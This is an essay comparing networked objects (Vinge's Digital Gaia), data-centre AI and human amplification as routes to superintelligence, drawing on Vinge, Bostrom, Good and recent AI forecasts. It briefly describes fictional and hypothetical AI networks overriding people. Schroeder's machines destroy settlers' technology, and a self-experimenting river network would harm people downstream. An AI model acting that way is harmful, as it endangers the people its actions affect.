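# Networked Objects, Data Centres and Amplified Humans: Three Routes to Superhuman Intelligence

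## Three ideas of a superhuman mind and where they came from

Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is a hypothetical intelligence far beyond that of the most capable humans. Writers disagree about what kind of thing would have it. It might be an AI system running on many specialised chips in a data centre. It might be a person or group whose abilities are extended by tools, implants or biology, which is usually called intelligence amplification, or IA. Or it might be a vast number of small computers inside ordinary objects, each able to sense or move something, that together do what none could do alone. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, called the last of these Digital Gaia.

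The three ideas are models of what a superhuman mind would be, and actual systems tend to mix them. Someone wearing camera glasses connected to an AI model in a distant data centre combines elements of all three. The models are still worth distinguishing because they differ on where the thinking would happen and whether a human would be part of it.

### Vinge's lists

Between 1993 and 2010, Vinge drew up several lists of routes to superhuman intelligence, which together include all three ideas. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) named four routes. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural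 intellect. Vinge called the arrival of such an intelligence the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would fail at that point. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge did not include small networked objects among the four routes, but he mentioned them later, when he imagined how the event might look. If networking had spread into "ubiquitous embedded systems", he wrote, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". Embedded systems are small computers built into objects whose main purpose is not computing, such as brakes or thermostats. Vinge seems to be describing where people would notice the intelligence, which could have started anywhere, more than proposing a fifth route.

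The networks on Vinge's 1993 list included people. He classed them, along with the interfaces, as intelligence amplification (IA), reasoning that any improvement in how people find and share information adds something to natural intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the paper, Vinge (1993) suggested that designers regard a team working over a local network as a "combination organism".

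By 2005 the networks had split in two. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, put the internet coming to life on one line and the success of "fine-grained distributed systems" on another. He also attached some reading to each path, which gives a fair idea of where he thought the ideas came from:

- For AI he cited the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good's argument was that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones.
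- For IA he cited Poul Anderson's story "Kings Who Die" (1962), the earliest he knew about amplifying intelligence by linking a brain to a computer, and his own "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), whose hero is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence.
- For fine-grained systems he cited Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus* (2001) and another story of his own, "Fast Times at Fairmont High".

On this reading list the networked-object idea is nearly forty years younger than the other two, and fiction is its only source.

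Three years later, Vinge (2008) gave five scenarios in *Signs of the singularity*, an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and listed Digital Gaia separately from the Internet scenario. The wording, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, is almost the same for both. In the Internet scenario, humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". In Digital Gaia, the network of embedded microprocessors does, and the only difference is that humanity is no longer included. Effectiveness is an odd test, since people could *consider* a network a superhuman being without it being conscious, and Vinge's phrase leaves open whether it would be.

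Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk at a conference on applied AI, returned to four paths and described them as "concurrent and interacting". He no longer listed biology separately. Digital Gaia now included devices "embedded in ourselves" as well as in artefacts, which makes it harder to distinguish from IA. In the same notes he described *Ventus* as a story of conflict between "cloudy 'big iron'" (large central computers) and ubiquity. This is about as close as he comes in his lists to contrasting the data centre with Digital Gaia.

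| | 1993 | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Computers that are "awake" | AI research succeeds | AI scenario | Artificial intelligence |
| Networks with people | Networks and their users | The internet itself | Internet scenario | Computer networks plus humanity |
| Networked objects | A remark only | Fine-grained distributed systems | Digital Gaia scenario | Digital Gaia |
| Interfaces | Intimate human-computer interfaces | IA through interface research | IA scenario | Intelligence amplification |
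| Biology | Improved natural intellect | IA through bioscience | Biomedical scenario | No separate entry |

The first row specifies no location for the machines, but it has become the data-centre route because large AI systems run in data centres. Interfaces and biology together make up the amplified-human route. The second row doesn't fit neatly into either route, but it is closer to IA because people remain part of the system that does the thinking.

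In 2010, Vinge asked what would follow if most or all of the paths succeeded, and he changed his favourite analogy to suit. He had earlier compared the Singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, but now preferred the Cambrian explosion, the period about half a billion years ago when a great variety of complex life forms appeared in a geologically short time. He left open whether the first kinds of mind to arrive would block the others.

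### What would count as superintelligence

"Awake" and "sufficiently effective" are hard to test for. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a definition that is easier to work with: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't meet this definition, because chess is only one domain. Bostrom had earlier explained in a piece for Edge that by intelligence he meant a range of capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The definition doesn't specify a material, so a person, a machine or a network could qualify.

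Bostrom then distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises his chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It is good at work that splits into parts, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, adds that it must think at least as fast as a typical person.

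Vinge had drawn part of this distinction in 1993. He called fast thinking alone "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a faster human-equivalent mind. For example, he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight, even from a thousand years of dog life.

The line between speed and quality can be disputed. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a contribution to the reading group, points out that a human can carry out by hand the steps of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that is thought able to compute anything computable. If so, no computable problem is strictly beyond humans, and a quality superintelligence would only be enormously faster at some of them. This seems right in principle but not very important in practice, because a person who died of old age a tiny fraction of the way through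 the procedure would have neither solved the problem nor understood it. The distinction still holds for what a mind can do in a usable amount of time.

Speed and collective superintelligence are easier to compare. The reading-group notes list three handicaps of the collective form: the task has to divide into pieces that can be done at the same time, the members spend effort on communicating, and each piece takes longer than it would take a fast mind. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would be only somewhat quicker than one. The notes therefore suggest that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective one could, at least as well. The exception they give is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, though even there one fast mind might try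 different approaches in turn.

The three forms don't match the three routes one to one. Digital Gaia looks like the collective, the data centre like the fast mind and the amplified human like the better one, but a data centre can also run many copies of a model together as a collective, and amplified people can work in teams. Bostrom also thought that any of the forms could eventually create the others. In his terms, they have the same indirect reach but differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do itself.

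*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Their work would total hundreds of thousands of person-years, roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

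Genewein and colleagues limit humans to the tools of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep moving. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at anything by first building an ASI and then asking it. They also considered counting a system as ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They thought this might be a much harder standard to meet, especially if people can amplify themselves a long way with AI, and they kept the first one.

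The choice of standard matters when comparing the routes. A machine might outdo every individual scientist, lawyer and engineer by a wide margin and still be worse than a well-run pharmaceutical company at getting a drug from the laboratory to patients. It would arguably meet Bostrom's general definition, but it would not be an ASI in the DeepMind sense. The two definitions are closer for the collective form, because Bostrom requires it to vastly outstrip any *current cognitive system*, which on a natural reading includes companies and research fields. The word *artificial* rules out calling an amplified person an artificial superintelligence, but one can still judge such a person, or a team of them, by the same standard.

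### Three senses of "distributed"

People often describe Digital Gaia as distributed intelligence and the data centre as centralised. This distinction covers at least three separate things: where the hardware is, who controls it, and whether there is one thinker or many.

The first is a matter of engineering. Each member of a network, from a grain-sized sensor to a data centre, is called a node. How well nodes can work together depends on the latency and bandwidth of their connections. Latency is the delay before a signal from one node reaches another, and bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. A connection can be good in one respect and bad in the other. For example, a van full of hard drives moves a huge amount of data per second of driving, but the first byte takes hours to arrive.

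Control of an AI system can stay in one place even when its hardware is spread out. Suppose a company trains an AI model, using data to set its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The company then copies the finished model to data centres in five countries and runs it there for customers. Running a finished model is called inference. Although the hardware is on several continents, the company still decides what the model is, who may use it and when a new version replaces it.

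Several thousand AI agents, which are programs that pursue tasks over many steps, could run in a single building. Some might write software, some might check it, and others might bargain with one another over computing time. The hardware would all be in one place, but there would seem to be thousands of thinkers. Who controls them is a separate question, because the building's owner might direct all of the agents or rent the machines to hundreds of customers who each direct a few.

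Counting thinkers is the hardest of the three. Even the five-country example is unclear, because every copy of the model has the same parameters but handles a different conversation. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single ASI may be a collective of millions of instances acting in parallel, and they set their threshold at the level of expert groups partly to avoid defining where an individual ends and a collective begins. They also sketch two different societies of advanced AI. In one, very large numbers of near-identical agents continuously share what they know and cooperate closely. In the other, highly varied specialists and generalists organise themselves through something like a market. Both could run on the same machines, so an observer could not tell from a map of the hardware which one was present.

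By definition, only Digital Gaia's hardware has to be distributed. If a million thermostats in a million homes all take their instructions from one manufacturer's server, for example, one firm controls them, and most of the computation may happen in its data centre.

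## The case for networked, sensor-equipped objects

In the full version of Vinge's Digital Gaia, objects exchange information directly with one another and act on it where they are, and no server holds all the information. A million thermostats controlled by one server are therefore a poor example of the idea.

### Reality as its own database

Vinge (2005) put the idea most plainly in an April talk to USENIX, an association of computer systems specialists. He suggested organising very large collections of data by using the physical world itself as the database. There, "every object knows what it is, where it is", and can exchange messages with nearby objects. A message passed from neighbour to neighbour could in principle cross the world.

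An ordinary database is separate from the things it describes, and it goes out of date. A warehouse's stock list might show forty crates on a shelf when someone took six yesterday. If every crate kept a record of its contents and position and transmitted it by radio on request, staff could get the information directly from the crates. "Know" in Vinge's sentence need only mean that an object holds correct, current information about itself, and a cheap chip is enough for that.

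Vinge also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that inventors borrow ideas from computing for physical objects, because he thought almost every trick in computing would turn out to have a physical counterpart. Text search, for example, might become a way to find one's keys. Programmers in the twentieth century had often done the reverse, borrowing metaphors such as desktops and folders from the physical world.

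By 2010, Vinge was describing Digital Gaia as a world with networked "sensors/effectors/logic" almost everywhere. Effectors are parts through which a system acts on the physical world, such as motors or valves. He called this a "clearcut, credible path" to the Singularity. Journalists often asked him whether the Singularity was just the religious apocalypse in technical terms, and he replied that Digital Gaia was closer, if to any religion, to animism, the belief that spirits inhabit ordinary things such as rivers and stones. In his 2008 essay for *The Singularity*, the *IEEE Spectrum* special report by Zorpette and Horgan (2008), he had argued that people could still dispute whether anything had happened if the internet became superhuman, but that Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would become so strange. He expected Digital Gaia to exceed human intelligence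 and to be nothing like it.

Nobody has to set out to build such a network, which is a large part of its appeal as a forecast. Kevin Kelly (1998), in *Embrace the Swarm*, counted 200 million computers in the world and 6 billion other chips inside everyday things. A chip in a car's brakes has to do only one job, so manufacturers can mass-produce it, and one industry observer estimated that it cost less to make than a ball bearing. Kelly expected about 10 billion of these chips by 2005. At first they would be "a billion dimwitted artifacts", but people were connecting them, one by one. Each chip is worth its cost in its own brake or rice cooker, so the network can grow without anyone paying for the whole.

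### Weiser's rooms and Berkeley's dust

Most of the engineers who worked on this had smaller aims. Mark Weiser, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, coined the term *ubiquitous computing* in 1988 for a future in which invisible computers in everyday objects would replace the PC. His 1991 *Scientific American* article, *The Computer for the 21st Century*, used the electric motor as a precedent. At the start of the twentieth century, a typical factory had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Small, cheap motors then made it possible to give every tool its own, and later to put many into one machine. The manual for a typical car in Weiser's day showed 22 motors and 25 solenoids, and drivers had no reason to think about any of them.

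Weiser's group built machines in three sizes: tabs about an inch across, pads the size of a sheet of paper, and boards the size of a blackboard. Weiser counted the things in an ordinary room that each size might replace, such as labels, wall notes, clocks and thermostats. He arrived at more than 100 tabs, 10 or 20 pads and one or two boards, so he set a goal of hundreds of computers per room.

Most of the early results came from location alone. Staff wore badges that broadcast their identity by infrared to receivers around the building. Doors opened for the right person, telephone calls were forwarded to whichever room the recipient was in, and appointment diaries were filled in automatically. To fill in the diaries, the system treated several people in one room as a probable meeting and the files on the room's screen as its probable subject. Weiser stressed that none of this needed a revolution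 in artificial intelligence.

Weiser's work only partly supports Vinge's case. Weiser thought the real power would come from the interaction of all the devices. But he wanted computers to fade into the background so that people could think about something else, and nobody at Xerox was trying to make the room itself intelligent.

Later in the decade, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, planned to shrink the devices to specks. *Next Century Challenges* (Kahn, Katz and Pister, 1999) described Smart Dust, a project to fit sensors, a processor, a power supply and a means of communication into motes of a few cubic millimetres. According to Government Technology's *Dust in the Wind*, Pister originally planned to drop cheap sensor networks over a battlefield, or place them in buildings, to monitor activity there. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics,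 reported early motes of 63 cubic millimetres and a design for silicon wings that would make them spin to the ground like maple seeds.

Kahn and colleagues preferred light to radio, because a mote has little room for an antenna and radio circuits use too much power. In the lower-power of their two designs, the mote reflected light instead of producing it. A base station lit the area with a laser, and three tiny gold-coated mirrors on each mote sent the beam back to the station. The mote could tilt one mirror thousands of times a second to make its reflection blink, and a video camera at the base station turned the blinks into data. Two Berkeley researchers had already sent up to a kilobit per second over as much as 150 metres this way. Many motes could report at once, because each appeared to the camera as a separate point. With a 256-by-256-pixel camera covering a square 17 metres on each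 side, the motes needed to be only about 6.6 centimetres apart.

These motes were less useful for Vinge's purposes because they could communicate only with the base station, which made them in effect one large sensor with scattered parts. Communicating with neighbours required the second design, which put a laser and a steerable mirror on every mote. The laser drew about a hundred times the average power a mote could sustain, so it could fire only in short bursts. Links might also work in only one direction, so a mote could keep answering queries from a node that would never receive its replies.

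The Berkeley paper nevertheless came close to Vinge's principle six years before he stated it. Kahn and colleagues listed self-identification and history tracking for "virtually any kind of physical object" among the motes' uses. They also noted that the motes still needed networking and application software to become a complete system. Heise's *Smart Dust* described a need for software for ensemble behaviour, preferably with the characteristics of a swarm.

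In *Sensors*, a ten-year technology forecast, Saffo (1997) gave a reason why some of the computing would have to happen inside the objects. Researchers wanted to damp the turbulence over a fighter's wing by covering it with 0.2-millimetre silicon flaps and placing equally small sensors between them. Saffo argued that even an infinitely fast computer in the fuselage could not control the flaps, because its instructions, limited by the speed of light, would arrive too late. Each element would need its own processor, sensor and effector.

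The physics here seems doubtful, because light travels the length of a fighter and back in roughly a tenth of a microsecond, and it's hard to see why a mechanical flap would need instructions sooner than that. A better reason is that thousands of flaps would otherwise each depend on a working line to the fuselage, and a fault in the one computer would disable them all. This reason is stronger for devices that are kilometres apart and connected by unreliable radio.

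### A river basin with no central computer

An invented river basin shows how networked objects might work together. Two tributaries meet above a town. Both have rain gauges and water-level gauges along their banks, the northern one has a reservoir with a motorised gate, and the town has pumps in its storm drains. The channel through the town can carry 300 cubic metres per second. Every device has a small processor and a radio that reaches only the few nearest devices.

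1. Self-location. Each gauge fixes its position by satellite. From the order in which rising water reaches it and its neighbours, it also works out which of them are upstream. If a flood carries the gauge half a kilometre down the valley, its recorded position changes with it.
2. Identification. Each device broadcasts what it is and what it can do. A gauge reports that it measures water level to the nearest centimetre. The reservoir gate reports that there is room behind it for another 1.2 million cubic metres.
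3. Exchange with neighbours. Heavy rain begins at noon. Every few minutes, each gauge sends its level and rate of rise to the devices just above and below it.
4. Shared local models. Each gauge has a simple model of its own stretch of river. The flow it predicts for the next gauge is the flow it measures now, delayed by the travel time between them, plus whatever rain and side streams add on the way. The next gauge takes that prediction as its input and makes its own. By two o'clock, the gauge where the tributaries meet has received two forecasts for six o'clock: 200 cubic metres per second from the north and 180 from the south. Together they exceed the capacity of the channel by 80.
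5. Local action. The gauge at the junction sends this excess back upstream. The processor at the reservoir calculates that holding back 100 cubic metres per second for three hours around the peak would take 1.08 million cubic metres, which is within its free space. The gate closes partway, the pumps empty the storm drains early, and the forecast for the town falls to 280.
6. Learning from the result. The peak arrives twenty minutes early, at 290. Forecasts for the upper stretches were correct, so the error must lie in the last one. The gauge there shortens its travel time and raises its estimate of how much water runs off wet fields.

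Together, the devices forecast a flood and prevented it, though none had a map of the basin. If one gauge failed, its neighbours could use a cruder model of the area it had covered.

The town would still depend on semiconductor chips. In his April talk, Vinge warned that these could be a single point of failure for civilisation, because they are everywhere and certain parts are identical. He thought varied software would probably not all fail together, but he was less confident about the hardware, which an electromagnetic pulse, for instance, could damage across a wide area. As one precaution, he suggested encouraging hobbyists who work without semiconductors.

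### From coordination to general intelligence

The basin is still about as narrow as a chess program. It deals only with water, and its designers chose what it measures, what counts as a flood and which actions it can take.

The difficult step comes after the sixth, when coordination would have to become general intelligence. If the peak arrives earlier every year because landowners in the hills are felling trees, the gauges will only keep shortening their travel-time estimates. A generally intelligent system would suspect a cause that none of its gauges measures. It might look for evidence in the movements of timber lorries and then work out whom to persuade. It would also have to choose between conflicting aims, such as whose field to flood when the reservoir is full. Faster radios and better forecasts wouldn't provide any of these abilities.

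Vinge's answer in April 2005 was, roughly, that nobody would program this step by hand. He sorted future software into programs that people can prove correct, projects that conventional engineering can manage, and what he called "Mongo Projects", which customers badly want but cannot specify. He expected biological models to become more important for problem solving, and he described programming as an exercise in evolution, embryology, training or sociology. People had tried some of these approaches for a long time, and he thought the hardware might finally be good enough for them. He also expected the resulting software to waste enormous amounts of computing power in ways that would be hard to trace, and he asked whether anyone should trust it with life-critical applications, which would certainly include flood defences.

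This is a list of methods that might work, with no explanation of why a network of objects would be a good place to use them. Of these, training has since gone furthest towards general ability, and AI companies do it mainly in data centres. Engineers could connect the gauges to a model trained there, or put a small copy in each gauge. The basin might then cope with the lorries, but its general ability would have come largely from the data centre.

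Others have relied on emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack. Amato (2000), in *The Planet Itself Is Becoming Self Aware*, compared cameras, microphones and strain gauges to the sensory tissue of a body. He predicted that linking them would give Earth a new kind of planetary self-awareness, with effects as surprising as the emergence of consciousness from life. This argument is only an analogy. Amato's sensors also feed their signals to computers that store and analyse them, and those computers could just as well be in a data centre.

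The most specific proposal comes from Karl Schroeder. Vinge cited his novel *Ventus* for the whole idea. In *Alien Phenomenology, Object Oriented Ontology, and Ventus*, Schroeder describes how the designers of an artificial ecosystem filled a planet with microscopic machines that would investigate whatever they were part of. The machines in a tree would work out that it was a tree, and every object would then explain its uses to the settlers: "I am flint, you can build a fire with me." To do this, the machines had to invent their own categories, which the gauges in the river basin cannot do. But this ability also led them to classify the arriving settlers on terms the settlers did not share, destroy their competing technology and fit them into the ecosystem.

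Schroeder calls this independence *thalience*. FoAM's *Thalience* suggests how it might begin. A robot stacks blocks, knocks them over and builds a model of the world from its own experiments, and later versions do the same with harder problems. This at least offers a mechanism for independence, since experiments can lead to concepts that no designer supplied. But a river basin that learned this way would have to open and close its gates to see what happened, which could harm people downstream.

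They might also object to its aims. In an interview with FactorDaily, Schroeder described AIs in his stories that believe they are particular natural systems, such as watersheds, rivers and forests. He thinks this would limit their ambitions, and gives the example of a superhuman AI that believes it is a brick and wants only to remain one. The river is a less reassuring example, because an AI that believed it was a river might see nothing wrong with a flood.

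### Intelligence at the scale of a planet

In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and the theoretical physicist Sara Walker present an idea related to Digital Gaia, but without invoking superintelligence. They define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge on a planetary scale, where that knowledge forms part of how the planet's connected systems work. They draw on James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep Earth habitable.

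Frank, Grinspoon and Walker describe four stages in a planet's development. In an immature biosphere, life has little effect on the planet as a whole. In a mature one, feedback between life, air and water helps keep the planet habitable. An immature technosphere, which they think Earth has now, is a worldwide system of technology that undermines the conditions it depends on. A mature technosphere would help maintain those conditions.

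On this view, intelligence can belong to a collective with no centre, and knowledge counts only if it affects how the planet runs. A network that prevented floods would be a small step towards the fourth stage. But the mature biosphere of the second stage had no human-level thinkers, so a planet could do well by this standard without being able to do mathematics. The paper offers a framework and doesn't test any predictions about networks of devices. It gives some support to Vinge's idea that a planet-wide system could be intelligent in some sense, but very little to the claim that one would be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

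### Whether a connected world would think

The main objection is that connecting objects and giving them sensors doesn't make them think. In Zorpette and Horgan's report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi illustrated this with a digital camera. A sensor chip with a million light detectors, each either on or off, can record 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different patterns. But each detector works independently, so a million of them are collectively no smarter than one. Koch and Tononi were writing mainly about consciousness, which they thought required a single system whose parts affect one another, but their example counts equally against the idea that intelligence will come from sheer numbers of sensors.

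In the same report, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that sheer processing power is not "a pixie dust" that solves every problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also in that report, recalled asking Peter Norvig of Google in 2007 whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, probably the largest in the world at the time. Norvig said they had not. In *Vinge's Singularity*, Treder (2008) supposed that engineers could put a supercomputer into a grain of sand and network millions of the grains. He asked where the software would come from, and where anyone would get the necessary understanding of how intelligence arises in people.

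Vinge had raised a version of this problem himself. In his September 2005 talk, he suggested that the most software can achieve, E, might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, H, so that E = k log H for some constant k. If a thousand units of hardware give an effectiveness of 3, then a million give 6 and a billion give 9, so a million times as much hardware only triples the result. He offered this as a half-joking counterpart to Moore's law, with no data behind it, but under such a rule Digital Gaia would run out of objects long before it became superhuman.

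Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is set in that kind of world. It features localizers, dust-sized devices that sense their surroundings, work out their relative positions and pass on messages. They are nearly the same as the objects he described in his USENIX talk. Vinge says the story takes place thousands of years after hardware and software stopped improving. The localizers never become intelligent, and people use them to spy on one another.

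In the FactorDaily interview, Schroeder replies to this kind of objection that "intelligence is always distributed". He says there is no such thing as a brain in a box, because people think with their bodies, tools and societies as well as their brains. This is a good argument against drawing a sharp line between a thinker and its surroundings, but it doesn't show that any surroundings will think if they are connected enough. A carpenter may think partly with tools, but that doesn't mean a collection of tools can think without the carpenter.

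A better reply is that the devices in the river basin, unlike the detectors in a camera, change what their neighbours do, act on the water and correct their models when these turn out to be wrong. No single neuron understands anything either, so a lack of understanding in the parts cannot rule it out in the whole. Norvig's answer is weak evidence about a network of this kind, because Google had built its machines to run services such as search, not to learn as a single system from acting on the physical world.

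This reply makes Digital Gaia harder to dismiss, but it doesn't supply the missing step. Brains have a particular organisation that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and nobody has shown that gauges, valves and brakes would develop a comparable one just because connecting them was profitable. Vinge's criterion does allow a less demanding kind of success. A network that ran rivers, power grids and harvests better than any human institution might be "sufficiently effective" even if nobody could hold a conversation with it. But he was probably wrong that such a network's intelligence would be hard to deny, since people would mostly notice its results, such as a river that no longer flooded.

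## The case for the data centre

The data-centre route at least partly explains where general intelligence would come from, a question Digital Gaia leaves open. AI companies train large models on many specialised chips, and these models can write software, run experiments and discuss most subjects. People who expect superintelligence to arise this way think that further training will take such models well past human level, and that the models will do more and more of the work of improving their successors.

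### Good's self-improving machine

The idea of machines designing better successors is decades older than the chips in today's data centres. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby to cost many times as much, but one with that of a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how they had built it, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would all happen in 1978.

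Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the short version that Vinge cited, in which an ultraintelligent machine designs even better machines. Good also expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, roughly what large AI models simulate today.

Strictly, Good's argument shows only that the machine could design better machines than people can, but people designed the first one, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. The argument is weaker on timing, because it doesn't specify how long each improvement would take. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each one after that is twice as hard to find as the one before. If every generation of machines does research three times as fast as the last, the next improvements take 8 months and then a little over 5, and any number of them would fit into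 three years. If every generation is only one and a half times as fast, they take 16 months and then 21, so progress slows even though the machines keep getting better.

Genewein and colleagues describe these as two competing dynamics. When the speed-up is stronger, growth can become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. In theory, this leads to infinite growth in a finite time. In natural systems, some resource runs short well before that and growth levels off in an S-curve, but nobody knows where AI research would level off.

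In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence first, partly because the alternatives looked weak. Genetic selection takes a generation to produce an adult, he doubted that brain implants would do much for healthy people, and he expected better networks and organisations mainly to help the other routes. Machines also had much more room to improve, since a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor at the time ran through about two billion cycles a second. He was much less sure when machines would reach superhuman intelligence.

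### A country of geniuses

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can spend hours, days or weeks on a task without supervision. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies can run at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

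The number of copies comes from how companies build models. Training a model takes a huge cluster of chips, which is still available when training ends. Amodei expected that the same resources could then run the millions of copies, so the other geniuses would arrive at about the same time as the first.

The DeepMind standard for superintelligence comes to 300,000 person-years of work if the group has 30,000 experts. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do the equivalent of ten million person-years of work in a year, and would finish 300,000 in about 11 days. This estimate counts only effort, and assumes that the work divides neatly and that no copy has to wait for an experiment.

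Amodei doesn't make that assumption. He says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", which is close to what Pinker said about processing power. He expects several things to hold the geniuses back:

- Cells, animals and hardware have their own speeds, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can choose between, and smarter ones might still have to wait for a bigger accelerator.
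- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments change slowly.
- Physical laws don't change at all.

He thinks intelligence would gradually find ways around most of these, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. This seems plausible, but it also means the country would depend heavily on the world outside the data centre.

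In 2024 Amodei thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. He repeated his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. Fortune (2026) reported that he now thought such systems might appear within one to two years.

### Which digital advantages need a data centre

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. They compared computers with brains, which leaves open whether a data centre has these advantages over a million scattered devices.

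Engineers can make exact copies of an AI system almost anywhere it runs. They can copy its memory along with its program, so a new copy starts with everything the old one had learned. They can also stop, store and restart the system. These abilities would be as useful in a network of river gauges as in a data centre, although a gauge's memories of its own stretch of river wouldn't help a gauge in another valley.

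Substrate independence means that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer and can move to a better one, perhaps while it is running. Parts of it might run on different kinds of hardware in different places. If anything, this favours dispersal, but many devices aren't powerful enough. A large model won't fit in a thermostat, and splitting it among thousands of thermostats would mean sending intermediate results between them at every step.

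Engineers can increase processing speed by making each step of a calculation faster or by running more calculations at once. A dispersed network suits the second approach if the calculations are independent. But a long chain of reasoning, where each step needs the result of the one before, gains little from extra devices, and delays between them would slow it down. Concentrated hardware has a clear advantage for such reasoning.

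Data centres and networked objects are more evenly matched on input and output speed. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds because a lot of hardware can process the text together. A billion sensors could collect far more information than any data centre produces for itself, but most of it would stay on the devices that collected it unless the network had enough bandwidth to bring it together.

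Similarly, a dispersed network could have a large working memory, but reading and writing it quickly would be difficult. A billion devices with a megabyte each would hold a petabyte between them, but each device could quickly reach only its own megabyte. Genewein and colleagues count both the size of the memory and the speed of reading and writing it as advantages.

AI systems can share what they learn in two ways. They can record their experiences for others to learn from, and a dispersed network could send these recordings overnight if necessary. But a recording of one system's decisions doesn't always show what would have happened if it had decided differently. Identical copies can also share learning directly, by averaging the small corrections that training makes to each copy's parameters. For a large model, this means repeatedly moving enormous amounts of data, which is much easier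 inside one building.

So the data centre's main advantages over Digital Gaia are fast chains of reasoning, quick access to a large memory and close sharing of what the copies learn, all of which are useful for difficult intellectual work. The other advantages are good reasons to prefer digital minds to amplified humans, but they don't depend on where the hardware is.

Genewein and colleagues also mention that high bandwidth may be a disadvantage. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that people form deep models and abstractions because they can take in and give out so little information. A machine with plenty of bandwidth may not need to develop them. Training on human text seems to pass on some human abstractions, but it isn't clear that this is enough.

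### How long models can work alone

A machine that did research by itself would need to work for long periods without help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls that length the model's time horizon.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that. This time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the faster rate, it would grow eightfold in a year, from 12 hours to 96, which is more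 than two working weeks.

A model that fails half the time is not reliable in the ordinary sense, although Anthropic describes these as tasks that models can complete reliably. Someone who handed a model a 12-hour job would still have to check the result. METR is also running out of long enough tasks. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is near the top of what it could measure without new tasks, and it regards higher values as unreliable. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Such errors are far too small to explain the rise since 2024, but it is unclear from these measurements whether the newest models are still on the trend.

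### AI that does AI research

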